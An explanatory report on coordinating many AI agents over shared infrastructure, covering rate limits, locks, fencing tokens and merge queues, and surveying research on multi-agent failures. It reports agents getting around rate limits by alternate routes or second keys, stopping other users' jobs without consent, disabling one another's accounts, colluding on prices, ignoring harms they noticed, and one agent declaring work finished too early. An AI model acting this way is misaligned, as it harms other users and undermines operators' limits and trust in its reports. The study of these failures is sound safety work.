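Request limits do little to stop an agent from shutting down servers, because one command can remove many. A velocity cap limits how much an agent or program can change in a given time. Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 80 at peak. If the control software removes no more than five in any ten minutes, the service takes about 40 minutes to fall below 80 even if every agent makes the same mistake, so engineers have time to step in.

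The cap has to apply to all agents together. With a separate cap for each, ten agents could remove 50 servers at once. It should also cover routine work, since the deployment that started GitHub's outage of 6 August briefly removed capacity. (AWS planned a cap of this kind for its load balancers after the October 2025 outage.)

A cap on how fast agents may remove servers does not count servers lost to crashes, so operators also need to set a minimum number of working servers and block any removal that would go below it. Both limits can do harm when servers should be removed quickly, for example if an attacker has taken over many of them.

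A staged rollout introduces a change in steps and checks the system's health before each one. GitHub was moving traffic to Microsoft's Azure cloud this way when an incident on 21 May 2026 showed that the new environment was not ready. GitHub stopped moving more traffic for about a month, then resumed under a rule that the environment must be verifiably healthy before each step.

GitHub had no such protection for some of its settings. On 17 June, an invalid configuration change made most of Copilot's advanced chat models unavailable in every region for 54 minutes. The company is now working on rolling out configuration changes gradually and reversing them automatically if the number of available models suddenly drops.

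A staged rollout catches only faults that appear while it is under way. The faulty code behind Google Cloud's June 2025 outage reached every region unnoticed because no policy had used it yet. If several agents roll out changes at once, a drop in system health does not show which change caused it.

A change freeze stops all changes for a period. It keeps new faults out while engineers work on an existing one. In a 2019 outage listed by Huang and colleagues, Google's engineers halted a configuration rollout and shed load. But a freeze can also delay repairs and security patches. If agents keep preparing changes in the meantime, many may arrive together when the freeze ends, so operators would need to release them gradually.

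### How AI agents can get past a limit

An ordinary client that reaches a rate limit does what its programmer wrote, but an AI agent trying to finish a task may look for another route, such as downloading a web page instead of calling the API, or using a second access key. *GitHub's Recent Crisis Has a Simple Fix* (Tuman, 2026) argues that agents will respond to a simple limit by starting more parallel work, but gives no measurements to support this.

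A company can also exceed the intended limit without any agent trying to avoid it. Suppose a service can handle 10,000 requests a minute and allows each agent 60. If one company runs 200 agents at that limit, they send 12,000 requests a minute and overload the service.

Tuman therefore proposes a queue for each organisation, in which a team that has just pushed 50 commits might wait ten seconds before its next 50. But when agents share a limit, one agent stuck in a loop can use up the allowance of all the others. A service can reduce both problems by setting a limit for each owner and a smaller one for each of that owner's agents.

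GitHub has had trouble with rate limits that applied too broadly. In April 2026, a faulty cache of rate-limit data delayed jobs. GitHub turned the cache off and changed its service so that limits applied separately to each installation of an app. GitHub (2026) also reported a related incident on 9 April, in which new sessions of its Copilot coding agent stayed in a queue for longer than expected.

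A limit per owner doesn't protect a service if many owners are busy at once. In Google's example, a service with 10,000 processors gives four large customers limits that total 13,000, which works only if they don't all reach their limits at the same time. Customers whose agents share a schedule or a model are more likely to do so.

Counting requests can also miss how much work they cause. Google found request counts to be a poor measure of load and recommends measuring processor time or other resources directly. The problem is particularly large with agents because one instruction can start hours of work. According to *GitHub Weekly*, GitHub paused new sign-ups for several Copilot plans and tightened usage limits because a handful of agent requests could cost more than the plan's price.

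### Rate limits in practice

Rate-limit errors are common in software that calls language models. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring company Datadog, analysed records from more than a thousand of the company's customers. In February 2026, 5% of calls to language models failed, and rate limits caused 60% of those failures. In March, 2% failed, and rate limits caused nearly 8.4 million of those failures, almost a third.

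In Datadog's data, the share of all calls that hit a rate limit fell from about 3% to less than 0.7% in a month, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the usual rate. The data include simple applications as well as agents, and one task can produce several errors by retrying. Datadog suggests that agent loops, retries and quotas shared across an organisation can turn a short burst of calls into a lasting failure, but it does not report how often this happens. It recommends ending an agent's loop after a fixed number of calls or tokens.

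Agents are not always to blame when an account reaches its rate limit. PHP Boy Scout's *I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (2026) describes a GitLab account that kept hitting its limit while twenty agent sessions were running on it. The developer blamed the agents before tracing the problem.

Ordinary automation reaches limits too. In November 2025, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside code that projects use, hit a rate limit in another GitHub service and could not complete about 57% of its jobs on time. GitHub fixed this by starting jobs more slowly and raising the limit.

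The software that enforces limits can fail. On 13 April 2026, an infrastructure change left too little computing capacity for the service that manages Copilot's rate limits and quotas. Requests to Copilot's cloud agent failed for about 20% of users, according to GitHub (2026).

Better overload protection can let a system do more useful work. In August 2026, GitHub reported that improving this protection for its code storage let it serve 6.4% more traffic and cut the longest delays by 78%. GitHub did not say how much of that traffic came from agents.

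Many companies can also send requests elsewhere when a model provider rejects them. Datadog found that more than 70% of organisations used at least three models, and it recommends a gateway that can switch between providers. Switching helps a single company, but if many leave a failing provider at once, they can overload another, as in Google's example of a cascading failure. To prevent this, the second provider would have to limit how much extra traffic it accepts, and the gateways would have to wait when it refuses requests.

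## Ways to order changes and settle who may make them

Rate limits and retry budgets slow agents down, but two slow agents can still overwrite each other's work. In the configuration-file example, agent A erased agent B's new database address by saving an old copy of the file. Preventing this requires either a rule about who may change the file or a store that rejects writes based on an old copy.

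### Locks, leases and fencing tokens

A lock lets one agent at a time use a resource, and the others wait until that agent releases it. If the agent crashes first, they wait forever. Lock services therefore often grant leases, which are locks that expire after a set time.

An agent may not notice that its lease has expired. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) recommends fencing tokens for this case. A fencing token is a number that the lock service raises each time it grants the lease. Each agent includes its token with every write, and the store refuses a write if it has already accepted one with a higher token. The timeline assumes a 60-second lease.

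| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | gets the lease and token 33, reads the file | | |
| 5 s | pauses while its model reasons | | |
| 60 s | loses the lease without noticing | | |
| 65 s | | gets the lease and token 34, reads the file | |
| 80 s | | writes with token 34 | accepts the write and remembers 34 |
| 90 s | writes with token 33 | | refuses the write |

Without the token, the store would accept A's write and B's change would be lost. A could not prevent this by checking its lease just before writing, because it might pause again after the check, or the network might delay the write. Kleppmann cites an incident in which GitHub's network delayed packets by about 90 seconds. An AI agent may pause that long while its model works on a hard step.

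The store can refuse token 33 only once it has seen token 34. If A's write had arrived at 70 seconds, the store would have accepted it, and B would then have overwritten it with a file based on an earlier reading. B can prevent this by presenting its token when it reads. Tokens also work only if the receiving system checks them. An ordinary email server doesn't, so it will send a late message even if the sender's lease has expired.

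Lease length is a compromise between interrupting agents that are still working and waiting for agents that have crashed. An agent that reasons for five minutes loses its claim during normal work if the lease lasts one minute, but an agent that crashes while holding a one-hour lease can block the others for up to an hour.

A lock service can also mistakenly let two clients hold the same lock. Redlock, a method that spreads a lock over five servers, grants it to any client that at least three of them accept. Kleppmann shows that if one server's clock jumps forward, the lock expires early on that server, and a second client can then get the lock from three servers while the first still acts as if it holds it. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann accepted some of its points but kept his conclusion. Such a failure does little harm when the lock only prevents duplicate work, but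 when the lock protects data, Kleppmann recommends fencing tokens and a lock service whose correctness does not depend on clocks.

Agents that need several locks can also deadlock. If agent A holds the lock on the configuration file and waits for the database, while agent B holds the lock on the database and waits for the file, neither can continue. Programmers can prevent this by making every program take its locks in the same order. That is difficult with an AI agent, which often finds out what it needs only as it works.

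### Version checks at the moment of writing

Under optimistic concurrency, agents work without locks and the store checks for conflicts when they write. Each item has a version number. If both agents read version 7 of the configuration file and B's write creates version 8, the store refuses A's write because A started from version 7. A then has to read the file again and redo its change. (The Enactors in the AWS outage lacked a check of this kind.)

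Redoing work after conflicts adds little time to a short task but a great deal to a long one. Suppose other agents change something the task relies on at random times, once every ten minutes on average, and each conflict forces the whole task to restart. An attempt at a task of t minutes then finishes undisturbed with probability e^(−t/10), so the task needs e^(t/10) attempts on average, which is 1.1 for a one-minute task, 2.7 for a ten-minute task and 20 for a thirty-minute task.

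A store that checks only the item an agent writes can miss conflicts. Suppose two servers share a load that either could carry alone, and two agents each have to upgrade one of them. Each agent sees that the other server is running and takes its own down. Both version checks pass because the agents wrote to different items, and the service goes offline. Database researchers call this write skew, and Khan shows that the same pattern defeats simple snapshots of what an agent has read. The store can prevent it by also checking whether anything the agent read has changed. But agents read widely, so many of the conflicts it reports will be irrelevant to the task.

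Measurements of the overhead differ. In Khan's tests, version checks that covered what agents had read used about 8% more tokens on one kind of task and made no clear difference on the others, while locks used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Conflicts added much more overhead in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, where an agent that lost had to restart its whole task. In Khan's model, a conflict discards only one step of reading, generating and writing.

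Lyu and colleagues timed one run of the canary task under each method:

| Method | Time | Canary correct |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | no |
| Locks | 53.1 s | yes |
| Version checks, restart after a conflict | 63.7 s | yes |
| Messages about changes | 32.8 s | yes |

With locks, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The software broke the deadlock by undoing the release agent's work, and that agent then waited about 21 seconds in all. With version checks, the release agent lost about 32 seconds of finished work.

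The messages work only because the software also fixes an order for the agents before they start. Lyu and colleagues show why with two agents, one told to set x to half of y and the other to set y to half of x. Suppose both values start at 8. The first agent sets x to 4. The second learns of this and sets y to 2, so the first sets x to 1, and they never stop. If messages go only from the earlier agent to the later one, the run ends with x = 4 and y = 2, the same result as if the agents had taken turns.

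### Transactions, and actions that nobody can undo

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If something goes wrong partway, the database rolls back, restoring the earlier values. It can do this because it controls the data and has kept the information needed to undo the changes.

Rolling back the sender's database does not remove a sent email from anyone's inbox. Deleted data is lost unless someone copied it beforehand, because the command that deletes a database does not contain the rows it deletes. Restarting a server a second time does not restore the connections users lost during the first restart.

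Such cases need a compensating action, which offsets an earlier one, such as a refund or a second email correcting the first. Compensation can fail, and it does not undo everything the original action caused. If an agent shuts down a server because of a mistaken email, sending a correction does not restart the server.

Lyu and colleagues give every tool that changes the system one part that saves what is needed to undo the change, one that makes the change and one that undoes it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves the database's structure and rows. Payments and external emails cannot be undone, so the software holds them until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

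The researchers also had a helper agent build such tools during a series of 71 cluster problems. It ended with 25 tools. Twelve of them changed the system, and the helper found a working reversal for each. An agent limited to these tools solved 63 of the problems, compared with 45 for an agent with free use of the command line. The researchers attribute the gain to the list of tools, which gave the agent ideas about what to inspect, so the result provides little evidence about coordination.

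*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds an agent's messages and other external actions in an outbox until the end of a task, while the agent works on a private copy of the files. The software then checks the task as a whole before releasing anything. This can catch a problem that no single step reveals, as when an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises it and posts the summary to a chat channel. In 45 test tasks designed to end in a forbidden action, Cordon stopped all 45 in time, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. Undoing a task's local changes took a median of about four milliseconds. The tests covered harmful combinations of steps within a task, not clashes between two agents' tasks.

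*Atomix* (2026) orders transactions separately for each resource. A transaction takes effect only after the coordinating software confirms that no earlier work on the same resource can still arrive. One slow agent can therefore hold up every later transaction on that resource.

Rolling back the agent itself can also make it repeat an action, such as a payment, because it loses its record of what it did after the restore point. Wang and colleagues cite demonstrations of this in existing agent frameworks. They also cite a benchmark, LIMBO, in which attaching an identifying key to every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. In their own analysis of 95 failed runs, restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the cause was a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

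Whether to check an action first or undo it afterwards also depends on how much harm a failure would do. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran agents on two machine-learning projects at Amazon, where one experiment cost about 760 times as much in the first project as in the second. Checking the code before each run was worthwhile for the expensive experiments, which took 9 to 19 hours, while for the cheaper ones it was enough to discard failures afterwards. A failed experiment in these projects mostly wasted the project's own computing time. On shared infrastructure, a failure can also harm everyone else before it is undone, which favours checking first even when the action itself uses few resources.

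### Merge queues

A merge queue puts proposed code changes in order and tests each one together with the changes ahead of it. If changes A, B and C are waiting, it tests the main program with A, with A and B, and with all three, and it can run these tests at the same time. If A fails, the queue removes it and tests B and C again, because their tests included A.

Such a queue can catch the semantic conflicts that its tests expose, and agents working in parallel have many chances to create them. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. Many of those overlapping changes would have been unrelated.

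A queue falls behind when changes arrive faster than it can merge them, and adding machines helps only up to a point. Suppose each change passes with probability p. The queue tests w changes at once, merges those ahead of the first failure, and starts again. The average number merged per round is then p(1 − p^w) / (1 − p).

| Chance that a change passes | 1 tested at a time | 10 at a time | 100 at a time |
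|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 9.5 | 63 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 7.6 | 19 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

At a pass rate of 80%, running 100 tests at once instead of 10 adds almost no throughput, because an early failure invalidates nearly all the tests behind it. Tests that fail at random have the same effect as bad code. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025) describes a queue that halves the number of simultaneous tests after a failure, an idea borrowed from TCP. It also describes testing changes separately when an analysis finds that they do not overlap. This is faster, but only as safe as the analysis, which could miss a link like the one between the price cache and the bulk update.

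When there isn't enough time to test every change, somebody has to choose which to leave out. In a scenario from *Worse Together* (2026), four agents, each responsible for one pull request, share a single test machine for the last 105 minutes before a release, but they need 130 minutes in total. The best plan is to merge three changes and drop the fourth, so one agent has to give up its task.

According to *BulkPR-Bench* (2026), a queue that processes changes in order may also merge a combination that passes every public test but fails hidden safety checks, or reject changes that are valid only together. For example, if one pull request renames a function and another updates all the code that calls it, each fails alone, so the queue would reject both.

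### Owners, coordinators and announcements

The mechanisms so far resolve conflicts between changes that agents have already decided to make. A team can also try to divide the work so that fewer conflicts arise.

| Form of organisation | How it avoids conflicts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One owner per resource | no other agent may change it | an owner acts on an old reading of someone else's resource |
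| A coordinator that assigns work | it gives conflicting tasks to one agent, or in sequence | work waits for it, and its mistakes affect everyone |
| Agents announce their plans | others adapt before they start | the message is late, vague or ignored |
| A shared record of intended actions | agents check it before choosing a task | agents queue to use it or forget to update it |

Ownership rules would not have protected the canary, because the repair agent changed only existing services and the release agent only created a new one, so neither changed anything the other owned. Announcements work better when they are precise, as the message in STALE was, but the agents in CooperBench often ignored even clear ones.

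Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tried several of these forms while running hundreds of agents on one project, a web browser written from scratch. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents had equal status at first and claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some kept the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

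Cursor then replaced the lock with version checks, which were simpler and more robust. But the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes instead, and no agent took responsibility for the whole. Cursor solved most of these problems by separating planners from workers. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and workers completed them without coordinating with each other.

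Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the first versions of this design also had trouble. One had to wait for its slowest worker. In another, a single agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged the work, and it began to stop at random and declare the work finished too early. In the final design, a planner can hand part of the project to a subplanner, and each worker uses its own copy of the code and sends back one report. Cursor also removed an "integrator" that checked and merged all the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

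At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour. A merge queue whose tests took half an hour would have had to merge 500 changes per round. By the formula above, that requires a pass rate of at least 99.8%, however many machines the queue has. Cursor tried requiring every commit to be fully correct, but one small error could then halt the whole system, as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin instead accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggests a separate branch that an agent cleans up before each release.

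Lin's account is the fullest public description of coordination among so many coding agents, but it is a company's report on its own system. It is also not a controlled comparison, since Cursor changed models as well as designs along the way. Errors were easy to tolerate in this project because nobody relied on the browser and Git kept every earlier version. On a live database, users would run into errors before another agent fixed them.

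### When a message or a coordinator fails

Dividing work among agents makes them depend on messages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested this dependence in more than 29,000 runs of agent teams on 100 tasks, from online shopping to software repair. They made messages disappear, arrive late, repeat old content, lose parts or carry altered content. Teams with a flat structure succeeded in 53.0% of runs with these faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

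This does not show that groups without a leader are more robust. In the sequential team, a planner instructed a worker, whose results went through a verifier to a final decision-maker. The flat team had the same chain plus a link that sent the worker's results directly to the decision-maker. Five of the six faults in the main test affected the results as they left the worker, where the extra link carried a second copy. When the fault affected the earlier request to the worker, the teams' success rates differed by no more than half a percentage point. The grading could also count a correct answer as a failure if the supporting evidence had not arrived.

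The experiment therefore mainly supports giving agents a second route to the same information. An agent can sometimes create that route by looking again. In website-administration tasks where sequential and hierarchical teams using one of the models lost an observation, 74 of the 82 runs that later obtained a new observation succeeded, and all 28 runs that never obtained one failed. Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while changing to the flat structure rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. A second route does not help if the same fault reaches both routes. It also leaves some errors that are hard to see. When a message arrived with parts missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures showed no immediate sign of trouble.

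An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), ranked the structures differently. It tested faulty agents rather than faulty messages, and accuracy fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. The researchers attribute the hierarchical teams' smaller loss to a higher-level agent that saw several agents' answers to the same question. The two rankings are compatible because in both studies the best structure gave the decision-maker more than one source.

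A coordinator can fail outright. Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A backup coordinator could take over, but the system would need something like a fencing token to keep the original from issuing orders if it came back online.

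### Agents that belong to different organisations

Cursor could change its agents' roles because it ran every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common authority there is over the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can control the others' agents directly. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

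Reid and colleagues propose that an organisation first work out which of these describes its system, then choose controls it can apply, decide whether to deploy at all, and identify where it depends on others. For open environments, one option they consider is tightly restricting what the agent may do. Other options, such as standards for identifying agents, need collective work. Reid and colleagues based the framework on existing research and did not test the controls.

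Much of the coordination in this section can work in the federated case, because the owner of a resource can enforce it. A cloud provider can refuse a write with an old version number no matter which company's agent sent it, and the owner of a test machine can decide whose change to drop. Agents from rival companies need only follow the owner's rules and don't have to trust each other.

Changes are hard to order when a conflict spans resources with different owners. Suppose one company's agent moves traffic away from a struggling cloud provider while another company's agent shuts down spare capacity at the provider receiving that traffic. Each provider receives a valid request, and neither can put the two in order. The companies could agree to announce such moves, but each might prefer to keep its plans private or to claim capacity before the other does. Reid and colleagues expect conflicting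 incentives to cause new failures once several organisations share an environment. They describe the gaps where no existing organisation can act on a risk and leave the choice of policy to governments.

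## Whether aligning each agent is enough

Developers mostly train and test AI models one at a time. If every agent were aligned, shared infrastructure might be able to do without the limits, locks and queues described in the last two sections, depending on what "aligned" means.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the word for an AI system that acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. They call this the "thin" meaning and note that other writers use a "thick" one, which also requires the system's actions to be good. For shared infrastructure, it helps to separate three standards, each stricter than the one before:

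- A *task-aligned* agent does its assigned task as its principal wants.
- A *harm-avoiding* agent also avoids harms that it can foresee.
- A *rule-following* agent also follows rules that work when everyone follows them.

### Agents that do their assigned tasks

Task alignment is not enough. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two Claude Code agents working on the same app in separate copies of its code. Each wrote a file changing the database's structure and numbered it 267, and the second file silently overwrote the first. Both agents worked for the same person, so no conflict of interest caused the loss.

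Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with almost identical objectives can produce disastrous outcomes. For example, they can cause a metastable failure, in which a feedback loop such as a retry storm keeps the system down after the trigger is gone, even though each client follows a sensible rule.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that checking each agent separately cannot guarantee that the combined system is safe. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can send emails but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, so both would pass separate tests, but together they can leak them. The proof concerns forbidden capabilities, not outages, and it does not imply that combined systems usually fail.

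If the principals want incompatible things, task-aligned agents bring the principals' conflict into the system, as the performance agent and the cost agent did. Hammond and colleagues think that situations in which one side can gain only at the other's expense are fairly rare, and that well-meaning people often end up in conflicts they could have avoided. Agents could help with these avoidable conflicts, but only if they can do more than follow their own instructions.

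### Agents that avoid harms they can foresee

An agent that tries to avoid harm can still cause an outage if it does not know what other agents are about to do. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and is receiving 950. Ten agents check the load at the same moment, and each has a job that would add 10 requests a second. Each expects the load to rise to 960, which is safe, so they all start and the load rises to 1,050.

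If each agent were more cautious and used only a tenth of the spare capacity, it could add at most 5 requests a second, and none of the jobs could start even though the service has room for five of them. To do better, the agents need to know one another's plans or have some way to take turns.

Agents can also notice a harm and leave it to others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by comparing single agents with teams running the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

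No program could meet both goals on the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while the budget allowed treatment for at most 14 people. The agents therefore had to favour either safety or cost, and the researchers could measure which.

The other main task was a program that recommends 50 of 90 news articles. The goals were at least five million views and at most 5% misinformation. The 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views between them, and 72% of them were misinformation. (The misinformation goal was out of reach too. Only about 45 of the articles were accurate, so any 50 had to include about five false ones, or 10%.)

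Each team had a project manager that divided the work among eight coders, which could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. Teams did worse than single agents on safety, but the gap did not consistently grow or shrink with the models' capability. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught by teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model, was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing a single agent that runs the same model.

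Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, teams running Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice harm to patients, or try to fix the harm they noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored about 0.24 higher than teams on a safety scale from 0 to 1. The difference fell to 0.04 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

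The figures may overstate how much these behaviours explain, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random and the model that searched the transcripts for them had access to each run's result. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did giving the team a group chat or telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file. Either change alone worked less consistently. In the sepsis task, the combination brought teams back to about the level of single agents. In the news task,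 the remaining gap was no more than a few points for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams still scored 8 points lower.

The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some for unethical projects. Opus 4.1 again showed a clear gap, and adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above those of a single agent. Most of the other models had smaller gaps.

These results show that a model can avoid harm when it works alone but fail to in a team. They do not show that avoiding harm is insufficient, because an agent that notices a harm and ignores it is not avoiding harm. On shared infrastructure, the same habit could lead an agent to finish its own task and ignore a disk that is filling up. But the experiments involved no outages, and all the agents in a team worked for one operator, who could appoint a safety lead. Agents from unrelated companies have no common operator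 who could appoint one.

### One agent per user, or one for everyone

In 77 scenarios across four settings, *Worse Together* compares a team of agents, each working for a different user, with a single coordinator that serves all the users. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best achievable result when the team's agents could communicate.

| Setting | What the users share | Coordinator: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Team: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
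|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | a limited budget of tokens | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merge queue | one or two test machines | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | a fully booked calendar | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
| Personal assistants | a group order or booking | about twice the team's rate | – |

In the personal-assistant setting, one user made a particular request, such as only a side dish, and the researchers checked whether the final order matched it.

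The teams fell short for different reasons. With the token budget, many agents never acted. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that acted fell from 82% to 25% as teams grew from four to 16 agents. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, so a good result for the group can hide harm to individual users.

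Personal assistants often acted before reading their messages. In 94–99% of completed runs, the agent that placed the final order had been sent the user's request or worked for that user, but it had the request in its context in only 47–67%. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The order honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of unchanged reruns. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

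These settings resemble shared infrastructure more closely than those in *Aligning AI Teams*, because agents compete for a limited resource on behalf of different people. But the resources only run short and don't collapse under load, so the experiments cannot show how often such agents would cause a retry storm. The researchers also designed the scenarios to create competition.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of having several agents. A coordinator sees every user's request and can turn one user down to help another. The score measures the group's result, but each user in a team asked only for their own work, so an agent could be fully task-aligned and still lower the score.

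### Rules that work when everyone follows them

Agents can sometimes do as well by following a rule as they would with a coordinator, the way computers using TCP slow down after losing packets. In the merge queue in *Worse Together*, teams reached 97% of the best result when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead told them which change to drop. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well if they knew the priorities, and Sonnet 5 agents did if they also knew which change to drop.

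At the clinic, the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' results in the table.

A rule that tells every agent to do the same thing often does not suit the problem. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 6.0 jobs when the agents received no number, 5.1 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. Different numbers helped because they divided the choices better within each group, even though agents across all the groups chose the more popular option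 about equally often with common and with different numbers. Different numbers did not help another model, Haiku, which always chose the same option.

Agents also have to follow the same rule. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of moving right to let an ambulance pass, and another on the Indian convention of moving left. Either convention works if everyone follows it. When the two models shared a simulated road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The model is old and the simulation is simple, but more capable models could have the same mismatch because it does not depend on a lack of skill. Two companies could give their agents different rules for who backs off first.

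Finally, agents and their principals should gain little by breaking the rule. Suppose a service can handle 1,200 requests a second, and a rule limits each of 100 agents to 10, although each would like to send 20. An agent that breaks the rule doubles its own speed and raises the total load by only 1%. If all 100 do this, the load reaches 2,000 requests a second and overloads the service.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an extreme case in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They started programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs.

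A service can remove most of the gain by enforcing the limit itself, and its safety then no longer depends only on each agent's alignment. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that operators should place essential constraints at interfaces, protocols and resource boundaries, where operators can check them without relying on the agents' good character. In the personal-assistant setting, written rules telling Claude agents not to override each other or order too early improved their results, but they remained well below the coordinator's.

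### Do these risks need separate treatment?

Hammond and colleagues argue that risks from several agents differ from those from single agents and need their own research, tests and regulation. They distinguish miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should not. The unpredictable gaps reported in *Aligning AI Teams* support their call for testing agents together.

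Collusion strengthens the case because it limits how far developers can solve the other problems by making agents more cooperative. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects developers to find it difficult to encourage cooperation while preventing collusion and conflict. On shared infrastructure, agents that cooperate well could take turns but could also help one another get around a limit.

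Much of this case was a forecast when Hammond and colleagues made it in 2025. They wrote that most of the risks had not yet emerged, and several of their experiments used models that are now old. Their categories also cover more than outages, which engineers can often prevent without a theory of collusion.

Meiklejohn calls the overwritten file a lost update, a problem database designers have dealt with since the 1970s. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this comparison. They gave teams of up to five agents 20 small programming tasks, either assigning the tasks in advance or letting the agents choose. Teams that chose their own tasks had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. Agents in the teams that chose edited the same files at once, overwrote finished work and started tasks before the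 code they depended on existed.

A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, also gave a rough upper limit on how much faster the teams could work. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, n agents can speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Five agents can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work can run in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20% can. Teams with assigned tasks had a median speedup of 1.36. Teams that chose their own tasks had a median of 0.88, so the median team was slower than a single agent.

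Mieczkowski and colleagues also point out that the comparison has limits, because agents exchange messages in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and can fail by misunderstanding a task instead of crashing. A known remedy such as a version check can reject an outdated write, but it cannot determine which of two conflicting goals should prevail. Remedies also help only if someone applies them, and random delays were missing in Google's June 2025 outage.

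More capable agents might learn to coordinate without much help. Anthropic's best evidence is an experiment where three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. The agents did not know about one another at first, but they soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Many disabled one another's accounts or wrote scripts that repeatedly stopped one another's programs. Most of the 120 runs with each of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

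Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often left conflicting changes unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents, which ran the most recent model in this test, merged most of their changes while working extensively on shared code.

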